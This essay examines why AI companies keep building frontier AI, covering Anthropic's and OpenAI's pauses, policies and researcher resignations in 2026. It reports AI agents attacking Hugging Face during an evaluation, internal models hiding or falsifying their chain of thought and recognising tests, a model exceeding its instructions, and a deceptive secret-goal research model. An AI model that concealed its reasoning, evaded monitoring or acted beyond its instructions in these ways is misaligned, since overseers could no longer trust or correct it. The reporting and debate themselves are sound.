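OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a different aim that month. On his blog, as quoted by Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and concluded that developers should share the technology so that nobody has the ring. A company that wants many people to have AGI has little reason to step aside and let one careful project finish first. This is a serious new reason for building AGI, but it depends on OpenAI being able to give the public its most capable systems.

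### Anthropic's case for a careful company at the front

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. They chose to build it anyway, partly because safety researchers need powerful models to study. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology and would suffer if the company ran short of computing power or missed a new training method. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

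Events have largely supported the argument that safety researchers need to work with frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compared using the models of 2023 to improve alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. But if researchers still have that much to learn from current models, they don't yet need a more capable one. The argument also doesn't show that safety researchers must train frontier models themselves, since another company could give them access.

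Anthropic's founders also hoped to influence their competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers behave, and that if a careful company succeeds commercially, others will copy it. He calls this a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He thinks Anthropic can in this way make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist.

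There is some evidence for this. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as a race on safety, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practice is inadequate. He adds that the companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given the evaluators all the access they promised.

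The central claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the AI industry as it would have been without Anthropic, but parts of it are easier. Someone could list the safety practices that rivals copied from Anthropic, and estimate how much sooner those rivals released new models because they were competing with it.

Amodei also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or why Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. The promise would be stronger if it included a measurable condition, like the tenfold increase in viral growth at which EcoHealth Alliance had agreed to stop.

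### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic once had something close to such a condition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and required stricter protections at each level. If the company's models were about to outgrow its protections, it would pause training until the protections caught up, so the burden of proof was on Anthropic.

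In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay that warned of civilisation-level damage from AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause, and the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

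Anthropic applied the replaceability argument to a whole company, and it is right that pausing alone might achieve little. But under the 2023 policy, its decision to stop depended on its own safeguards, which it could measure and improve. Under the new policy, that decision also depends on its rivals' progress. Anthropic now has the weakest obligations when the race is close, which is when companies are most likely to neglect safeguards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of Amodei's November essay, reports his estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would commit it to a pause.

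Version 3.0 relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for preventing theft of its models, preventing misuse, improving alignment and influencing policy. Outsiders can use it to see whether the company is falling behind, but unlike the old pledge, it does not oblige Anthropic to stop training if it misses a goal. Mowshowitz is also wary of such documents. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's AI safety law, which he takes as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

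### What the pauses of 2026 reconsidered

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents of its own. Most of the pauses that followed affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from rewards.

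| Company and month | What stopped | What the company wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning of its latest models, for two weeks | Control over its agents |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Alignment and security |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Safeguards against agents reaching outside systems |
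| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's tendency to exceed its instructions |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model, until at least January 2027 | Alignment, and protection of the model against theft |

All five pauses were about precautions. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg reports. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Less than two months later, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These decisions delayed the company's work and probably cost it money. But OpenAI was asking how to train and release such models more safely, and in its public explanations it did not ask whether it should keep making them more capable. The flu researchers had used their 2012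 pause in the same way.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident prompted it, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if the improvements are inadequate in January, though smaller research projects continue during the delay. Amodei presents all this as an experiment, so Anthropic could drop it without breaking a promise.

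Amodei's September essay came closer to re-examining the project itself. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He concluded that companies had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly.

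Amodei did much of what the duty to re-examine requires. He stated his earlier view and the facts behind it, explained which facts had changed, and drew a conclusion that could cost his company money. But he reconsidered only how fast to build. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting", and in November he repeated that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable.

The November essay also proposes laws. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, with an exception for safety research. The most likely reason for the shorter wait is competition, since a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI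 notes that he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think these proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They disagree with Amodei that careful work can make such systems safe enough, and Anthropic's whole strategy depends on that assumption.

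### Models that staff do not trust

In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described a further problem to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. Some want to keep such models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. (Some researchers have gone further and resigned.)

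The employees worry partly about monitoring. Developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to catch dangerous plans. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version. There are many sources, but they are anonymous and do not show how many employees agree. Neither company's published reply denies the problem. OpenAI told Mills that it adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

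If the employees are right, several of the justifications become weaker. Altman's hope that nobody will hold the ring of power depends on sharing the technology, but a few companies would hold that power if they kept their best models to themselves. Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The argument that safety researchers need frontier models also depends on those researchers being able to see what a model is doing, which is harder if it conceals its reasoning. The argument for scientific benefit is less affected. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

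OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a condition for stopping in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, based on how well models predict text (Pachocki, 2026). A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores on OpenAI's main test of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity in models that scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

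He proposes that all developers agree not to pass a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This resembles Anthropic's old pledge, but it would also bind competitors, so no company would fall behind by keeping it.

The measurement needs work. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a sentence equally well overall, the one that splits it into more tokens has a lower average error per token, so it looks more advanced than it is. Developers could correct for this, for example by averaging over characters instead. It will probably be harder for them to agree on where to set the limit and who decides whether monitoring has improved enough.

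### The view that the danger is exaggerated

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has called these fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. He agrees that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but he does not think the fears justify regulation. He points to the enormous legal liability that companies would face if their models did damage. Nvidia sells the chips used to train these models, so Huang has a strong interest in the work continuing.

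The record so far gives the sceptics some support. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero allows that the year's hacks might show ordinary negligence across the industry rather than technology that nobody can control. If so, better security could fix much of the problem without a slowdown. But Amodei fears what more capable systems would do, and the lack of serious harm from today's systems is only weak evidence about that.

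Others suspect a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing before Amodei called for a slowdown, and Romero mentions the theory that the essay was marketing for the listing. But a warning can be true even if it is useful to a company, and Anthropic also listed existential risks to humanity in its prospectus, where companies tell investors what might go wrong.

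If the danger is exaggerated, Anthropic has less reason to stop, but it also loses its special reason for existing, since the world would have less need for an unusually careful company at the frontier. Amodei's other reasons for working on AI, which are mainly medical and economic, would remain. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Those benefits could justify building AI if the risks were small, but they are a weaker reason to hurry if a short delay would make the technology much safer.

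### The argument about China

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". One claim in this race argument, that a rival exists, is better supported than it was at Los Alamos in 1944, because Chinese companies openly build advanced models. It is uncertain how far behind they are, and whether an American lead would make the world safer after accounting for the danger of the race itself.

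According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a ninth to a quarter of the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, at least if China had to advance the frontier itself, and Romero thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American position. A modest slowdown is therefore compatible with the China argument. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to protect the lead meanwhile by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models.

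Neither government has embraced the idea. Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The White House did agree with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and it persuaded leading American companies to sign a voluntary accord to police themselves.

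Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, defeats its own purpose. A government has reason to race only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and other governments understand this. But if both are true, a government that is losing has a strong motive to attack or sabotage the leader before the leader wins. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would be better off if both held back, provided each could trust the other to do so, and that governments should therefore work on verifying an agreement instead of trying to win.

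The best case for staying ahead holds even without a decisive victory. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether China has stopped building, and if the United States stopped alone, an authoritarian government might be the only one with the most powerful systems. A country with a year's lead can spend part of it on safety without falling behind, and it has something to offer in negotiations. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strong against a sprint to superintelligence but weaker against just keeping a lead.

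However, a lead over China makes AI safer only if the companies use it to slow down, and their closest competitors are other American companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its own next model. Competition with China does not explain why American companies hurry to keep up with one another. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but he says some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.

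Mowshowitz, repeating a request by the writer Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show how much of the case for building rests on China. If Amodei said yes, a verified agreement with China would remove his reason for continuing. If he said no, Anthropic would want to build the technology even without a rival, and the case would have to rest on AI's benefits and the company's ability to make it safe. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would say no.

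## AI researchers who left, stayed or objected

Amodei and Altman can explain why their companies build AI, but each employee still has to decide whether the explanation is a good enough reason to keep working there. Since 2023, some researchers have left AI companies and published their reasons. Others have said they have the same fears but have stayed.

### Hinton and the OpenAI departures of 2024

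Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023. He had thought general AI was decades away. Fortune (2026) reports that he shortened this estimate and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. A researcher who thinks a dangerous technology is decades away can reasonably leave the precautions to later generations. Hinton could no longer rely on that reasoning after he shortened his estimate, even though no rival had dropped out and no government had changed its plans.

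The people who left OpenAI the following year were more concerned about their employer. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety. Other safety researchers left that year, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) quotes Leike saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Safety researchers who had accepted OpenAI's case for being at the frontier lost much of their reason to help it stay there if they concluded that the company was neglecting safety.

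### Sharma's letter and Turner's red line

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that many connected crises put the world in peril, and that human wisdom had to grow as fast as human power. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, and that Anthropic constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He also wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and hoped to study poetry.

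In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics". That is fair, but confidentiality agreements prevented Sharma from sharing two internal documents he had written about these pressures. His letter shows that he was uneasy, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether any particular reason for Anthropic's work no longer held.

Alex Turner, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, could point to a specific change in Google's policy. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published AI principles that also restricted weapons and surveillance. Google removed those restrictions from its principles in February 2025. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner notes that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement and later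 claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles".

In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Turner tried to get Google to refuse too. He wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. The staff never answered him. He also had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, hoping Dean would threaten to resign.

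NDTV credits Turner with rallying more than 250 employees behind a petition. In April, about 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees asked the company to refuse any classified work, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Google signed an agreement anyway. Turner learned of it from a group chat and left on 9 June.

Google says it was receptive to Turner's ideas and still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that although the contract describes these uses as not intended, it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner therefore regards Google's commitments as unenforceable.

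Turner also rejects a common reason for staying, that insiders can steer the company. He argues that the Pentagon deal was perhaps the clearest ethical test Google's AI project would ever face, and the employees who objected won no binding provisions. He asks when they would have influence if they had none then. This is strong evidence about Google and military contracts, but weaker evidence about less public decisions, such as whether to delay a model for more testing, where an insider might face less opposition. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

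Other people left DeepMind for similar reasons. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported in October that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned over the company's existing military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. A researcher can conclude that a project no longer matches her reason for joining it without believing that AI could end humanity.

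### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so unlike Leike, Sharma and Turner he had been directly making AI more capable. He resigned in early September 2026. In his post, much of which appears in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

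Coxon called it a "hubristic gamble" for a private company to enter such a race on everyone's behalf. He thought anyone who did so should be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed. He thus put the burden of proof on the builders, as the mirror-life scientists had.

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his breaking point was the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor, for example because they now often recognised when they were being tested. A report on the Hugging Face attack by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also shaken him a few days earlier. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. Evidence that Anthropic had behaved well so far therefore could not fully address his objection.

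Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. His warning is therefore harder to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the researcher had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. But the researcher had made suggestions. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies to slow down more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He did not say how governments would enforce such a ban, which is the hardest part.

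David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left about a month later. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this method no longer works now that AI is so capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its agents from going rogue in tests. Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

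OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's proposal would help most with human error and weak containment. It would help less with the models' behaviour, because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands what makes an AI system act as it does.

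### Zarkesh's case against staying ahead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train AI systems to operate computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. He left in about August 2026. He published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* in late November and updated it on 1 December (Zarkesh, 2026). In it, he explained that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

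Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere. They thought it would be better if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. But anyone who believes that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. This makes it easier to compromise on safety whenever a precaution might slow the company down. Zarkesh was increasingly disturbed by how strong the case for a precaution had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

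Zarkesh thinks this reasoning explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also believes that competition weakened particular safety policies, such as the pledge to pause and a plan to stop offering zero data retention, both of which Anthropic abandoned. Zero data retention is an arrangement under which an AI company does not keep what its customers send to its models.

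Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large model and moving researchers to safety work, but he finds its overall effect hard to justify. He believes it has sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier, by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the output of Anthropic's (distillation). He also thinks its hostile view of its competitors and of China has hampered cooperation.

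Zarkesh argues that the race and the distrust reinforce each other. Anthropic justifies pushing ahead largely by saying that it cannot trust anyone else to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. If OpenAI turned out to be reasonably responsible, Anthropic would find it harder to defend its own speed on safety grounds. Its employees have a similar personal incentive, because many see themselves as altruists and would find it painful to learn that their work had done harm. In such a position, he writes, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He did not realise how much this had biased him until he left and spoke with hundreds of people outside the company.

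Zarkesh wants Anthropic to stop justifying its existence by a low opinion of its competitors, and to use its position to help them slow down together. He does not conclude that it should close. He calls OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity scores "a true olive branch", because the company gave up closely guarded information without any promise that others would do the same. He concedes that these scores are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a limit based on them, but any limit will favour somebody and leave room for judgement. He fears that a company convinced it must stay ahead will always find a reasonable objection to any limit, and may not be able to tell whether its real motive is competitive.

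According to ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, Zarkesh also criticised Amodei for dismissing OpenAI's disclosure in a single sentence. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, and admits that he himself had been too prejudiced against Altman. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment.

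Zarkesh makes a good case that Anthropic has a motive for distrusting OpenAI, but the distrust could still be justified. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's suspicion has historical causes. His claim that Anthropic accelerated the race is as hard to test as Amodei's claim that Anthropic made it safer.

Anthropic has sometimes made very expensive decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports Amodei's list of them, which includes delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon, and he agrees that they were expensive. However, a critic's list in the same article includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is very close to the belief that Zarkesh wants his former colleagues to question.

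### Colleagues who agreed with Coxon and stayed

Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon had said while continuing to work there. Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better ...".

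Some of their colleagues privately felt much the same. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that they saw a group chat in which an Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's message, "It's what we've all been saying".

Hubinger's research suggests one reason to stay. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described his plan to build a version of Anthropic's model Claude that would deceive its users. The model would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. To run such an experiment, researchers need access to a capable model and the ability to retrain it. A safety researcher can therefore consistently believe that her company should slow down and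 that her own work should continue. This argument does not extend to capabilities researchers such as Coxon, since slowing down would mean slowing their work.

Marks explained that companies keep building despite the danger because they face commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead. Anthropic had given the second reason when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Some people stay for self-interested reasons. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), a talk before a film screening attended by many AI workers, Michael Nielsen described meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who thought humanity had about a 50% chance of extinction from AI. When Nielsen asked why they still worked there, the person answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen called this an unusually stark version of a conversation he'd had several times.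 Some of the other justifications he had heard seemed sincerely thought out, but too many seemed self-serving or self-deceiving.

Nielsen, who did non-weapons research at Los Alamos in the 1990s, compared these workers to the scientists of the Manhattan Project. He pointed out that people now defend the bomb by saying it ended the war or deterrence worked, but these reasons seem to have played little part in most participants' early thinking. He wanted his listeners to understand those scientists before judging them, and admitted he was not yet sure which choices to recommend.

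Staying can also make a project look more respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but argues that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The university scientists who boycotted SDI had similarly refused to lend it their institutions' names. Hubinger and Marks partly avoid this problem by stating publicly how inadequate current methods are, which does little to make Anthropic look safe.

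Researchers who stay to influence their company could borrow an idea from Turner and decide in advance which company decision would show that they have no influence, then leave if the company makes it. Otherwise they can treat every defeat as a reason to stay and try harder.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology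 and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after its release and, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 in September. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders signed it, and both companies endorsed it.

The signers asked for the means to slow AI down later, not for an immediate slowdown, and they did not spell out the possibility of human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks this careful wording let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same letter. It also makes it impossible to tell from the signatures how many employees wanted a slowdown in July, or how many would have left without one.

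The letter fits the duty to re-examine in one important way. Its signers accepted that a company might achieve little by slowing down alone, but they wanted to change that. If governments could verify that every company was keeping to a common limit, "someone else will do it" would no longer be a good reason to continue. Signing did not require anyone to stop work in the meantime, whereas Berg's group gave up their experiments in 1974 while they waited for better evidence.

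### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which Hindustan Times republished from The Wall Street Journal, gives both sides' accounts.

In 2025 all three had helped to write a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. By the following summer, employees at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says he had permission to discuss this with Greenblatt and that he removed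 company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had sent him disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

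OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It had not approved Signal for such conversations, but says this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

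Wang says OpenAI told her that it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without OpenAI's evidence. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, partly because a stolen design could help a less careful developer. But the dismissals could discourage criticism even if OpenAI acted for the reasons it gives. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and he wants clear rules for contact with outside auditors. OpenAI says it already works with outside safety organisations and plans further collaborations. Its research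 leaders also agree with the three that keeping models monitorable requires the whole industry to commit to it.

### Researchers who doubt the danger

The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, does not think an "intelligence explosion" is as real as people at Anthropic believe. Masad expects many bottlenecks that will take years to overcome, and does not think AI agents will be that much better than humans.

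If Ng and Masad are right, AI researchers do not need to justify a risk of human extinction, though they still have to consider smaller harms such as cyberattacks. Ng made his comparison in 2015, and it depended on dangerous AI being very far away. Hinton gave up that assumption in 2023, which gives anyone who still relies on Ng's remark a good reason to re-examine it. Masad's prediction about bottlenecks is more recent and easier to test, because developers will find out within a few years whether AI systems that help build their successors speed up progress.

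Researchers who sign open letters or resign tend to have strong opinions, so their views are weak evidence of what most researchers believe. The 2022 AI Impacts survey covered a broader group. Nolan reports that the typical respondent put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Only about 17% of the machine-learning researchers contacted responded (738 people), and those who worried about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

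These estimates predate the incidents of 2026, and they measure belief in a danger, not a sense of responsibility for it. Of three researchers who each give a 5% chance of extinction, one might resign, another might move to safety work, and the third might think officials should deal with the problem.

### What leaving changed

Coxon's resignation had the largest visible effect. His announcement had over 115 million views within a few days. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to Isaac and Conger, and that Saturday Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. The timing alone does not show that Coxon changed either company's policy.

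But the companies had been under other growing pressures all summer. More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter, and METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack in August. The day before Coxon's resignation made headlines, OpenAI's chief scientist warned that the world was unprepared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Coxon may have affected the timing of the companies' statements more than their content. Hubinger and Marks also made his warning more credible by confirming parts of it from inside Anthropic, so its effect did not come from his resignation alone.

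Google had already signed the contract, and Turner's departure did not change it. But he publicly described what he had proposed and how Google had responded, whereas Rotblat told almost no one his reasons in 1944.

Researchers who stayed can claim some results. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers, and the company later supported an AI transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its policy positions mainly to how fast its technology is advancing. Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, so the employees may be taking too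 much credit.

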